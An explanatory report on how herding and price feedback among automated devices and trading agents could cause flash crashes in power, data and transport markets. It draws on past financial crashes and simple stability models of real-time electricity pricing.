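# Flash crashes in energy, data and transport markets with many autonomous bidders

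## Flash crashes, and how power, data and transport markets work

A flash crash is a sudden, extreme move in price or available supply, caused mainly by participants reacting to one another rather than to news. It often reverses soon afterwards. The name comes from finance, where the best-known case is the brief collapse of US share prices in May 2010. Something similar could in principle happen wherever machines buy, sell or reserve things on their owners' behalf, as large numbers of batteries, car chargers, advertising programs and vehicles now do.

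In Britain, the supplier E.ON cut the night rate on one of its electric-car tariffs in October 2026 to 6.5 pence per kilowatt-hour from midnight to 6am, against 34 pence at other times, according to Auto Express' *E.ON delivers UK's cheapest EV charging*. Filling a 60 kWh battery costs £3.90 at the night rate and £20.40 at other times. A million households could plausibly have a similar tariff and a charger that waits for the cheap rate. The blogger tjthorne1, in *The Electric Car Revolution*, counts just over two million zero-emission cars on British roads at the end of June 2026, and people with home charging drive 89% of the country's electric cars, according to a review covered in Primary Ignition's *Treasury sets up taskforce to test home electricity tariffs* (2026). If a million cars were plugged in on an ordinary winter evening and all began charging at a typical 7 kW when the cheap-rate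 signal arrived at midnight, demand would jump by 7 gigawatts.

*Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a Sygensys study for Britain's grid operator, estimated that just 2% of the chargers expected in 2035 could cause a step in demand of 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts. Sygensys rated that as significantly more severe than the loss of supply in August 2019, which cut off more than a million customers. The actual midnight step would be well short of 7 gigawatts, since many cars need no charge on a given night, tariffs start at different hours, and randomised delays in the chargers stagger when charging begins. Sygensys still expected price-driven demand to produce ramps of several gigawatts.

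At the scale of a street there is better evidence. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, took real charging data from 96 British homes and ran them through simulated networks of 120 and 205 households. Cheap-rate charging created a new peak at about 01:00. Once more than 30% of homes had an electric car, that peak exceeded the traditional evening one, and in the most crowded scenarios it reached between 2.4 and 4 times its height. Moving the cars nearer to the transformer or further away made almost no difference, so the cause was the shared timing. (The charging was real; the strained transformers existed only in the simulation.)

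This is herding, in which many participants make the same move at the same time because they follow the same signal, rule or model. The chargers respond to a clock, and the night rate stays at 6.5 pence however many of them switch on. A flash crash would also require a loop, in which the chargers' demand shifts a price and other machines respond to the shift.

### What to keep apart

Electricity prices can crash without interrupting the power supply. In the second quarter of 2026, the German day-ahead price ranged from −€500 to €747.10 per megawatt-hour, according to *Slight increase in generation and consumption*, a bulletin from SMARD, the German regulator's data platform. Prices like these can ruin a trader, but they are auction results for the following day and don't themselves switch anything off. Conversely, a power cut doesn't require any action by traders. The British power cut of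 August 2019 happened when equipment dropped off the grid.

It also matters how many participants cause an absurd price. A trader who types 5,000 megawatts instead of 500 can cause one alone, and a check on that trader's orders would prevent it. In a collective reaction, each order looks sensible by itself but their combined effect causes the problem, so a check on any single participant finds nothing wrong.

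Disturbances also differ in how far they spread. An overloaded transformer cuts power to one street, but a disturbance spreads when a shared price, shared software or the grid itself links that street to other places.

Here, a device is a machine that changes its consumption, supply or requests automatically, such as a charger, a battery or a vehicle. An agent is software that decides and acts for an owner, ranging from a fixed rule ("charge after midnight") to a large language model. Agents and devices can do three things that matter for crashes. Bidding means offering to buy or sell at a stated price. Hoarding means holding back or stockpiling a scarce resource because others will probably want it or because its price may rise. Defection means breaking a commitment or a shared rule because doing so is advantageous.

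| | Power | Data | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding | A battery's software offers 10 MWh for the hour from 18:00 at €150 per MWh | An advertiser's software offers 2 cents to show one ad to one reader | A haulier's software offers to carry a load for €900 |
| Hoarding | The owner keeps the battery full all afternoon in case of an evening price spike | A firm keeps rented processors idle because it doubts it could get them back | A fleet parks empty cars near a stadium until fares rise |
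| Defection | A producer sells power a day ahead, then withholds it because the penalty costs less than the fuel | A host takes back a rented machine early for a customer who pays more | A driver accepts a trip and cancels when a better fare appears |

Storing power until the evening is a normal use of a battery, so hoarding is not always harmful. It becomes harmful when so many owners hold power back that the shortage they expect arrives early.

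### Electricity, from the day before to the bill

Kurz and Stricker (2026), in *Functional Architecture of European Electricity Trading Markets*, describe the European market as a series of linked stages, each limiting what traders can do in the next. Producers and retailers fix part of their volume long in advance, then set their main position in the day-ahead auction. On the exchange EPEX SPOT, bids close at noon on the day before delivery and results come out from 12:55 (Jhabli, AlSkaif and colleagues, 2026, *Modelling Regime Shifts in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets with State-dependent Hawkes Processes*). An algorithm matches offers and bids across countries, within the limits of the cables between them. In the simplest case, it accepts the cheapest offers first, and the last offer needed to meet demand sets the price for everybody. Since October 2025, the auction has traded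 all products in quarter-hour blocks, so an ordinary day has 96 prices in each zone (SMARD, *Net export of electricity in the first quarter*).

Some of those prices fall below zero, which means that sellers pay buyers to take electricity. According to Open Energy Tracker, this happens because some power stations cannot ramp down quickly, some subsidised wind and solar plants still earn money from producing when the price is negative, and some small units cannot be switched off remotely. Germany had 573 hours of negative prices in 2025, up from 457 in 2024, according to Energy Market Price (2026). National markets across the EU had a combined 1,223 in the first quarter of 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *Europe’s negative electricity price hours double in Q1* (2026). More negative hours do not necessarily mean lower prices. Spain's 797 negative hours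 in 2025 averaged −€1.46 and never went below −€15, while Poland's 352 averaged −€13.87 and reached −€132.95. Most negative prices are nothing like a flash crash, because sunny, windy Sundays can be forecast and the auction prices them correctly. However, negative prices give every flexible device in the zone an incentive to switch on in the same quarter-hour.

Forecasts made at noon are wrong by the next evening, so traders use the intraday market to correct for the errors. This market has three auctions, but most of it is continuous trading, which opens on the afternoon before delivery. As on a stock exchange, a new order trades as soon as there is a matching one, with priority given to the best price and then to the earliest order. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026) explains that European traders can trade any period of the coming day, whereas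 US real-time markets usually cover only the period immediately ahead. Cross-border trading stops an hour before delivery. Local trading continues until five minutes before delivery in Germany and right up to delivery in the Netherlands.

Participants can react to one another most easily at this stage, and there are signs that they do. Jhabli and colleagues fitted Dutch orders from January to March 2024 to a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event raises the chance of further events. They found the flow of orders strongly self-exciting and "near-critical", meaning roughly that each order sets off almost one more. Completed trades triggered new orders on the same side of the market, but new orders hardly triggered trades. However, a new wind forecast that reached everyone at once would also produce bursts of orders, even if participants were not reacting to one another. The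 fitting method also penalises values beyond the critical point, so the result is a poor guide to how often the market goes past it.

After trading stops, generation must still match consumption at every moment, because the wires store practically no energy. European grids run on alternating current at 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz, which EDF equates to 3,000 revolutions a minute. When consumption exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls below 50 hertz. When generation exceeds consumption, the frequency rises. Because generators on one connected grid turn in step, a reading at a single socket shows whether the whole grid has too little or too much generation.

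Grid operators correct the error with balancing reserves, which are power plants, batteries or loads that they pay to respond on command. TenneT's *Balancing markets* describes the order in which the Dutch system uses them. The first reserves react to the frequency within seconds, across continental Europe. A second group follows an automatic signal from the operator of the area where the error arose. If the imbalance is large or lasts, a person in the control room calls on a third. According to Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), Britain's operator can also buy imports and restrict exports, and then turn to demand control, which starts with lowering the voltage. Sygensys points out that this does not reduce the power car chargers take, because they draw constant power. If these measures are not enough, the operator has to disconnect customers.

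The last stage is billing for imbalances. Every connection to the Dutch grid has a balance responsible party, a firm that must match the power it buys and sells with what its customers and plants use and produce. If a retailer buys 100 MWh for a quarter-hour and its customers use 110 MWh, it pays the imbalance price for the other 10 MWh. That price usually equals the highest reserve bid that TenneT activated.

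TenneT publishes the imbalance price live, so battery owners can help the grid by departing from their schedules. If the grid is short and the price is €400 per MWh, an owner who scheduled nothing can discharge 5 MWh and collect €2,000. TenneT calls this passive balancing; it is also known as implicit balancing. It creates the feedback loop that the midnight chargers lacked. If the grid is short by 200 MW and 600 MW of batteries discharge in response to the same published price, the shortage becomes a surplus of 400 MW. This overshoot moves the price the other way, and the same batteries can then respond to the new price.

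Software already does most of this trading. Automated systems accounted for 44% of the volume on EPEX in 2020 and 70% in 2024, according to *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), the bulletin of ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. Daily transactions in European wholesale energy rose from one million in 2015 to more than 30 million in 2025. Yet only 671 of 21,169 registered firms have declared that they trade by algorithm, which ACER's analysts find hard to reconcile with what they see in the markets. The legal definition covers any program that sets the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement, so the 70% may include programs too simple to be called AI.

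The trading systems also carry a heavy load. Since 2024, Europe's shared intraday platform has handled far more orders than its designers planned for. Nord Pool's *Ensuring SIDC continuous trading stability through effective and fair corrective measures* (2026) counts about 87 million changes to the order book in five days of February 2026, on the buying side alone, in Denmark and Germany. ACER reports that Spain's regulator sanctioned three firms in 2024, in decisions open to appeal, for deliberately flooding the exchange with orders from fairly simple bots. Most of the orders were allegedly not genuine, and the aim was to slow the queue so that the firms' real offers came first when extra capacity to France opened up.

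Physical devices are playing a growing part in electricity markets alongside the traders. *One market into many* (Heynes, 2026), citing the national regulator's review, reports that Australia's grid-scale batteries grew from 261 megawatts at the start of 2021 to 6,100 megawatts at the end of 2025, and that they now set the wholesale price 16.3% of the time, up from about 1%. Evnex, which makes home electric-car chargers, finds that about 80% of charging on its 20,000 connected units in Australia and New Zealand happens off-peak, according to FutureFive's *Smart EV charging could save Australians $600 a year* (2026).

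### Data markets

A data market is one where software buys or sells data, access to audiences, or capacity to carry, store or process data. The most automated is online advertising. When somebody opens a web page or types a search, an auction for the ad space runs before the page has loaded. No person could bid in it, so advertisers use an autobidder, software that adjusts their bids to meet a budget or a target return. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, explain the basic recipe. The software predicts the value $v$ of showing this ad to this person and, for an advertiser with a fixed budget who wants the most value net of cost, bids

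$$b = \frac{v}{1+\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$ keeps an advertiser's spending in line with its budget. An advertiser with €100 for 10,000 auctions can spend an average of one cent per auction. If it spends faster than that, $\alpha$ rises and lowers all its bids, which recover when spending falls below that pace and $\alpha$ drops. Each advertiser's costs depend on the bids of the others, many of whom adjust their bids in the same way, so the feedback loop is built into the design. The paper, written entirely by people at Google, describes adoption as strong but gives no percentage.

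Among data markets, rented computing is the most like electricity. Cloud companies sell spare processors at a discount and use software to adjust the prices. They can take the machines back at short notice when full-price customers need them. Customers mostly use programs to request machines and to move work when they lose them. Blockchain users bid for space. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized, and each new block of entries has limited room, so users offer fees to have their entries included. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, the protocol raises a base fee after crowded blocks and lowers it after empty ones. Users can add a tip to go first, and trading bots compete hard for that position.

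The automated market for device data is still tiny. Data brokers sell phone locations in bulk, but people negotiate the contracts. Payments between machines for readings, such as a car buying a parking sensor's data for a fraction of a cent, are still largely limited to pilots and small crypto projects. Devices have hardly any continuously updated price to react to, so there is little that could crash.

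### Transport

Many transport companies use software to set a price, which customers can accept or refuse. Few hold auctions. Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber raise fares where requests outnumber nearby drivers, and airlines' systems open and close fare classes as seats fill. Some US motorways have express lanes whose tolls change every few minutes to keep traffic moving. Other systems allocate places without using prices. For example, when too many flights head for the same airspace, a computer at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, assigns them take-off slots.

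On a ride-hailing platform, software sets every fare and proposes every match, so a figure like the 70% on EPEX would not mean much here. The drivers are mostly still human, and they choose whether to head for the area with high fares and whether to accept a trip. With driverless taxis, the fleet operator's software decides where all the cars wait instead, and one rule can move hundreds of them at once.

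## What financial flash crashes showed

A selling rule used by one fund company played a large part in the crash of 6 May 2010. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each contract was worth about $55,000 that afternoon, and more than 15,000 accounts traded it that week.

### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

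The standard account is the joint report by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Prices had been falling all day on worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion to hedge shares it already held. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The same firm had made an earlier sale of similar size that also took price and time into account, and it lasted more than five hours.

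A rule like this relies on high trading volume as a sign that there are many buyers. CME Group counted 73,880 contracts traded in the five minutes from 2:30 and 247,653 in the five minutes from 2:40. Nine percent of the volume therefore rose from about 6,600 contracts to about 22,300 while the price was falling.

At first the market absorbed the sales. Some buyers were long-term investors, and others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and immediately sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The rest were mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a minute and never hold much for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 these traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. Then, with few other buyers left, they mainly traded with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about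 half of the total, and ended up holding only about 200 more.

These trades added to the volume that the selling program was following. Suppose each contract the program sold led to $k$ contracts of trading in the next minute, as fast traders passed it around. The program would then sell $0.09k$ contracts for each one it had sold the minute before, so its sales would grow by themselves once $k$ exceeded about 11. Nobody can calculate $k$ from the trading record, because other people were selling too, but the 14 seconds of frantic trading show that volume can soar when hardly anyone wants to keep what they buy.

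By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost about 5% in roughly four minutes. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the CME then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and were back near their earlier level within 10 to 25 minutes (accounts differ on the exact time). The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the rest by about 2:51, while prices were rising, so heavy selling was not enough to push the price down once buyers had returned.

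Individual shares hit their lows after futures prices had begun to recover. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once its price drops to a set level. These orders reached the market after many professional buyers had left. Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent between 2:46 and 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of 2:40.

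### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues based *The Flash Crash* on confidential CFTC records of every completed E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders from their behaviour on the three days before the crash, then examined how those accounts traded during it. The second-by-second relation between these traders' holdings and the price did not change. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. In the minutes before the low, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, close to the number Waddell & Reed alone had sold.

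The fast traders' programs apparently behaved as they did every day, and the market still crashed, as can happen in a collective reaction. It is less clear how much blame the fast traders deserve. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders' reactions had made the fall worse, and in a 2014 draft they wrote that the fast traders had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The published abstract keeps only the narrower finding that the fast traders' trading pattern stayed the same.

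In April 2015 the US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded alone from London. He had practised spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead others about supply or demand. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), Sarao's program kept five or six large sell orders a few price steps above the market from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern on 6 May. The orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all visible sell orders. When the program cancelled them at 2:40, they were nearly as large as all the buy orders combined. The court found that Sarao had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which regulators had already linked to the loss of buyers.

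It did not find that he caused the crash, and there are good reasons to doubt that he did. The large orders disappeared a minute or two before the steepest fall began, although Sarao kept placing others by hand until 2:45. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he had used the program on more than 400 trading days, nearly all of which passed without a crash. By the court's figures, the price dropped on average by a little more than one tick (the smallest possible step, about 0.025%) while the program was running, compared with about 200 ticks in the crash. The same orders may have done more harm in a market that was already fragile, but no trial tested this. Sarao agreed to the findings in a settlement and promised not to dispute them in public. He was ordered to pay about $38.6 million and, after four months in a London jail, received a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader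 blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used could not show whether Sarao caused the crash, because they leave out orders that never led to a trade, which included almost all of his. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) instead used the visible order book, ten price levels deep on each side and accurate to the millisecond. They found that imbalances in orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no relation to later price moves, and judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. But their data don't identify traders, and nobody outside the trading firms has seen the programs' code, so they couldn't rule out that some programs stopped buying when they detected a distant imbalance.

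In *The Flash Crash* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen offer a third explanation, that the links between markets failed. Normally a large seller in Chicago also reaches buyers in New York, because arbitrageurs buy in Chicago and resell in New York. When arbitrageurs stop, the seller reaches only local buyers, who may be few (Menkveld, 2017). This explanation is compatible with the regulators' account, since the large sale is still the source of the selling pressure.

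The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that published trade reports for a large fund tracking the same index were increasingly delayed as the crash went on. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again, or the delay may just have been a side effect of the rush of trading. The researchers call the idea preliminary. The evidence best supports the view that a very large, badly designed sale into a nervous market caused the crash, with Sarao as a minor contributor at most.

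### A broken program and a chain of forced sales

A single firm, the US broker Knight Capital, caused the crash of 1 August 2012. It had put new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old, unused function. That function sent out orders without checking whether earlier ones had been filled. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. The SEC reported that Knight was left with several billion dollars of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million.

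Some of those stocks moved sharply, but other traders did not join in on a large scale, and the disruption ended when Knight's system stopped. A limit on the firm's total orders would have prevented most of the damage, but such limits would have done little on 6 May 2010, when the fast traders were all well within their usual bounds.

The crypto crash of 10–11 October 2025 involved more than a million traders, many of whom were forced to sell by a rule on borrowing. Crypto exchanges let customers bet with borrowed money. Somebody with $10,000 can hold $100,000 of bitcoin, and a 10% fall then wipes out their stake. To avoid a loss of its own, the exchange sells the bitcoin shortly before that point, even if the customer wants to keep it. The sale pushes the price down towards the level at which the next customer's position has to close.

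The first push came from real news. Donald Trump threatened China with new tariffs on the morning of 10 October and announced an additional 100% tariff shortly before 5 p.m. Eastern time, after the US stock market had closed. Bitcoin dropped from about $122,000 earlier that day to about $105,000, with the steepest part of the fall coming within about half an hour of the announcement. Many smaller coins briefly lost more than half their value. The data firm CoinGlass counted over $19 billion in forced closures within 24 hours, affecting 1.6 million traders, and thought the true total was higher because exchanges don't report every closure. (The $19 billion is the size of the positions, which is much more than the money their owners had put in.)

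Two further rules deepened the fall. First, when forced sales could not cover the losses, some exchanges closed other customers' winning bets. Many of those customers had made the bets to protect coins they held elsewhere, so they now had a reason to sell the coins. Second, Binance, the largest exchange, valued customers' collateral at prices on its own market. One coin it accepted, USDe, is meant to be worth a dollar but fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying near a dollar on other large markets. Customers who had pledged USDe lost positions as a result, and Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

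Bitcoin traded at around $112,000 the next day, so less than half of the fall had reversed. A good part of the fall was probably a lasting response to the tariffs, with forced selling adding to it. The episode was therefore a less pure flash crash than the one in 2010, but a clearer example of a chain reaction.

### Which ingredients carry over

Both collective crashes combined a shock, thin liquidity, speed, some forced action and a rule that many participants shared, or, in 2010, similar limits on what they would hold. Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell without moving the price much.

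Shocks are common in all these markets. A power station fails, a video goes viral and advertisers chase its viewers, or a concert ends and 50,000 people want a ride. The markets differ in whether anyone has to respond. During the flash crash of May 2010, an investor could stop trading and come back at 3 p.m., but somebody has to correct a shortage on the grid within seconds.

The role of shared rules in financial crashes carries over best to power markets, where the midnight chargers all follow one tariff and the Dutch batteries all follow one live price. Ride-hailing drivers also see the same map of high fares, but each decides separately whether to follow it. The parallel is weaker in advertising, because autobidders use much the same formula but a shoe shop and a bank value the same reader differently, so their bids only partly move together.

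A battery can thin liquidity in the same way as a fast trader who will hold at most 4,000 contracts. It can absorb surplus power until it is full, and then it stops buying, perhaps at the same time as its neighbours. The trader chooses its limit to control risk and could raise it for a good enough price, but a full battery can't store more at any price. Storage also limits selling, because an empty battery can't keep selling into a falling price. Rented processors and nearby taxis can also run out. Advertising space is harder to exhaust because every page view brings a new auction.

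Reaction speeds vary widely in these markets. A battery can respond in under a second, but the imbalance price it reacts to changes over minutes, so the feedback between price and reaction is far slower than it was in Chicago. Demand on the grid can still jump sharply within seconds if devices switch together. An online ad auction takes milliseconds, while the software that manages an advertiser's budget may adjust over minutes or hours. On Ethereum, the base fee can rise by at most 12.5% per block, with a block every 12 seconds, so it needs at least six blocks, a little over a minute, to double. In transport, software can change a fare instantly, but extra cars take time to arrive.

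Forced action did the most damage in October 2025, and it takes two forms in power markets. The first is financial, because energy traders also have to post collateral, and a firm that fails to do so has to close its positions. When gas and electricity prices soared in 2022, European utilities had to find billions of euros at short notice. The second is physical, because many small generators have relays that disconnect them when the grid's frequency moves outside a set range. The relay protects the equipment but removes supply just when the grid is short of it, much as a forced sale protects the exchange but lowers the price for everyone else.

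This factor is mostly weaker in markets outside finance. An autobidder that has spent its budget stops buying, which calms the auction. An electric taxi with a low battery has to leave the road, but a whole fleet would seldom run low in the same minute. Cloud computing is closer to finance, because when a provider takes back rented machines, its customers' programs may all request replacements at once.

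### How a grid differs from an exchange

The five-second pause in 2010 stopped trading in the E-mini, and nothing else depended on trading during those five seconds. A power exchange can also halt trading, but homes and factories keep using electricity. Firms that still needed to buy power for the next quarter-hour would not have enough, and the grid operator would have to make up the difference.

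Shares can also be held until prices recover, whereas electricity is sold for delivery at a set time. Share prices recovered in 2010 partly because someone who bought an Accenture share for a cent at 2:49 still had the same asset at 2:50, so patient buyers could profit from the mistake. Electricity for the quarter-hour from 18:00 is worthless at 18:15. Buyers with storage can help by shifting their purchases, but everyone else has to accept the price at the time. However, each quarter-hour is a separate product, so an extreme price in one need not carry over to the next.

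Financial exchanges can also undo some of the harm from a flash crash. After 6 May 2010, the US stock exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 p.m. levels, and Binance could pay its customers back. An electricity exchange can sometimes cancel a mistaken trade, and a court can award damages after a blackout, but neither can undo the blackout itself.

Paid reserves give the grid a major advantage over the E-mini market. As Kirilenko and colleagues point out, nobody in that market had a duty to keep buying, so buyers could leave just when they were needed. Grid operators pay balancing reserves in advance to stay available. Continental Europe keeps 3,000 megawatts of its fastest reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of two very large nuclear reactors. The 400-megawatt overshoot in the earlier Dutch battery example would be well within that. Britain runs a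 separate, smaller grid with its own reserves, and the step in demand that Sygensys estimated for British car chargers would be a much harder test.

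## Theory: when price signals amplify swings

In the Dutch battery example, the batteries turned a shortage into a larger surplus. If they react to the surplus in the same way, the next imbalance may be smaller or larger than the last, depending on how strongly the price reacts to demand and how strongly demand reacts to the price.

### The basic loop

Suppose a grid operator sets a price for each five-minute period from the demand it measured in the previous one. Each extra megawatt of demand raises the next price by $b$. Devices respond to the price at once, and each extra euro lowers their demand by $d$ megawatts. Let $x_t$ be the gap between the price in period $t$ and the price at which the market would be at rest. That gap changes demand by $-d\,x_t$, which moves the next price by $b$ times as much:

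$$x_{t+1} = -bd\,x_t.$$

The product $bd$, called the feedback gain, is the size of a price deviation after one round of reactions divided by its size before. The minus sign means that the price alternates between too high and too low. This is the cobweb model, which economists first applied to farm goods because farmers who plant according to last year's price produce a glut one year and a shortage the next.

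If $b$ is €0.02 per MWh for each megawatt, 500 MW of extra demand raises the price by €10. If devices cut their demand by 40 MW per euro, the gain is 0.8. A price that is €10 too high then cuts demand by 400 MW, which makes the next price €8 too low and the one after that €6.40 too high, and the swings fade. At 60 MW per euro, the gain is 1.2. The same €10 error cuts demand by 600 MW, so the next price is €12 too low and the one after that is €14.40 too high. After ten rounds, or 50 minutes, the error would grow to about €62.

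The threshold is 50 MW per euro, which equals about 16,700 devices of 3 kW switching for each euro of price change. If owners spread their switching prices evenly between €40 and €60, it takes about 333,000 devices to reach the threshold. Far fewer are needed if the switching prices cluster. *The too-smart-for-its-own-good grid* (Hardesty, 2011) describes the worry that many people will set their appliances to start at the same price. If 50,000 chargers of 3 kW keep a factory setting of €50, their demand changes by 150 MW when the price crosses €50, and the gain near that price is far above 1.

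Those 150 MW can move the price by only €3, though. The gain determines whether swings grow, and the amount of flexible capacity limits their size. With 600 MW of devices, half of them running when the market is at rest, demand can move by 300 MW either way and the price by €6 either way. With a gain above 1, swings would then grow to that size and continue at it.

The slope $b$ also changes with conditions. Once the cheap power stations are all running, the next megawatt may cost far more. If $b$ is five times as large, the threshold drops to 10 MW per euro, or about 3,300 devices, so a market that is stable on a mild afternoon can be unstable with the same devices on a winter evening when supply is tight. The slope may also be steeper for fast swings. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2018), in *Pricing of Fluctuations in Electricity Markets*, plotted two days of New England prices from February 2011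 and found that the highest prices tended to follow surges in demand, not the hours of highest demand.

### From slopes to elasticities

Real supply and demand curves bend, so a single pair of slopes can't describe large swings. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter derived a general condition in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2011). In their model, the grid operator forecasts that demand in the next period will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of the final unit needed to meet that forecast. Consumers then decide how much to use based on that price.

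The condition uses price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. At each price $\lambda$, one divides the elasticity of demand by the elasticity of supply, ignoring the sign, and then takes the highest value across all prices:

$$\theta^* = \sup_{\lambda}\left|\frac{\epsilon_D(\lambda)}{\epsilon_S(\lambda)}\right|.$$

If $\theta^*$ is below 1, the price settles from any starting point. Near the resting price, this ratio equals the feedback gain. Supply rises by $1/b$ megawatts per euro and demand falls by $d$, so the ratio of the two slopes is $bd$. Converting both slopes to percentages doesn't change the ratio, because it multiplies them by the same factor.

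A value above 1 doesn't prove that the market is unstable. Roozbehani and colleagues give an example in which the ratio reaches 2 and the price still settles, because part of the demand ignores the price. Nor does a value below 1 guarantee calm. Small random changes in demand keep disturbing the market, and the average movement in supply from one period to the next can be as large as

$$\frac{C}{1-\theta^*},$$

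where $C$ depends on the size of the disturbances. The ceiling is $2C$ at a ratio of 0.5 and $10C$ at 0.9, so a market could become very jumpy well before it becomes unstable.

The three researchers also simulated a day of five-minute prices with demand between about 2 and 6 gigawatts. When price-sensitive demand replaced all but 7.5% of the fixed demand, the market was 51 times as volatile as it was without any response to prices. In another run, which kept 70% of the fixed demand, it was 2.3 times as volatile. The two runs also used different cost and demand curves, so the share of flexible demand doesn't explain the whole difference. The effect on volatility is minor if only a small part of the population responds to prices.

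These results describe prices and demand, and don't by themselves imply a blackout. The model assumes unlimited generators and power lines and ample reserves. The physical danger comes from a limit the model leaves out, which is how fast generators can raise or lower their output. Roozbehani told Hardesty that this limit would make it hard for them to follow wild swings in demand.

### Consumers who can wait

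In that model, consumption depends only on the current price, but a car that skips charging at 6 p.m. still needs the energy by morning. In *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets*, Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues (2016) modelled consumers who can postpone demand but find a growing backlog increasingly inconvenient. These consumers expect the next price to equal the current one. They end up using less than planned when the price has just risen and more when it has just fallen, so they respond to the change in price, not its level.

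Suppose that generating a quantity $q$ costs $\alpha q^2$ and a backlog of $q$ causes inconvenience worth $\beta q^2$. With $\varepsilon = \alpha/\beta$, price deviations follow

$$x_{t+1} = -\varepsilon x_t + \varepsilon x_{t-1}.$$

Zhou and colleagues proved that prices settle if and only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. For example, if a price alternates between €10 too high and €10 too low, it changes by €20 each round. The next deviation is then $20\varepsilon$ euros, which stays at €10 when $\varepsilon$ is exactly 1/2. In their simulations, prices settled at a ratio of 0.48 and diverged at 0.51.

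The ratio rises as waiting becomes less inconvenient, which is a problem for smart charging because a car that is parked for ten hours and needs two hours of charging can easily wait. However, a small penalty for departing from the original plan helps a lot. When the researchers added a penalty $\rho(u-q)^2$ for using an amount $u$ instead of the planned amount $q$, the threshold rose to $1/2 + \rho/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ plays the role of $\beta$. In the market that diverged at 0.51, with $\gamma = 4$, any $\rho$ above 0.04 made prices settle.

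### The economists' objection

Economists usually expect flexible demand to calm prices. When a power station fails and the price jumps, people who see the price use less, so the price rises less than it otherwise would. Tsitsiklis and Xu report general agreement that real-time prices can make wholesale prices less volatile. Some modelling supports this. *Price formation without fuel costs* (2024) simulates grids with a lot of wind and solar power and finds that slightly elastic demand cut the share of hours with a zero price from 90% to around 30% and steadied prices from year to year.

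Both sides can be right, because the same devices can dampen a price spike or amplify it, depending on when prices respond to demand. In the earlier market with a gain of 1.2, suppose a failure removes 500 MW for the rest of the day, which would raise the price by €10 if nobody reacted. If price and demand adjust to each other before anyone uses the power, the rise $x$ has to satisfy $x = 10 - 1.2x$, which gives about €4.50, less than half the original spike. If each price instead reflects demand in the previous period, the price is first €10 above its old level, then €2 below, €12.40 above and €4.90 below, in ever wider swings around the same €4.50 rise. Adding more devices shrinks the spike in the first case but makes the swings worse in the second.

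The dispute is mostly about how a market moves from one price to the next, and delay is only part of that. The basic loop also requires nearly all the devices to react in the same round. If only a fraction $a$ of them reconsider in each round, each deviation is multiplied by $1-a(1+bd)$ instead of $-bd$. With a gain of 1.2 and half the devices reconsidering, the multiplier is −0.1, so a €10 deviation shrinks to €1 and then to 10 cents. At that gain, swings grow only if more than about 91% of the devices react together. Fast batteries responding to the same live price might do so, but a mixed collection of appliances probably wouldn't.

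Forecasting matters just as much. In the day-ahead auction, a retailer can bid for 1,000 MW at €80 and 1,600 MW at €40, and the auction algorithm finds a price that already accounts for customers' reactions. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, Hirth (2026) simulated 100 German households on one local grid, half of them with a car that charges and sells power back according to the wholesale price. With prices fixed in advance, the local peak in imports rose by 260%, even after allowing for the extra electricity the cars used. When charging across the country could raise the wholesale price, the local peak rose by only 5%. Of the 38 simulation studies Hirth reviewed, 34 used fixed prices.

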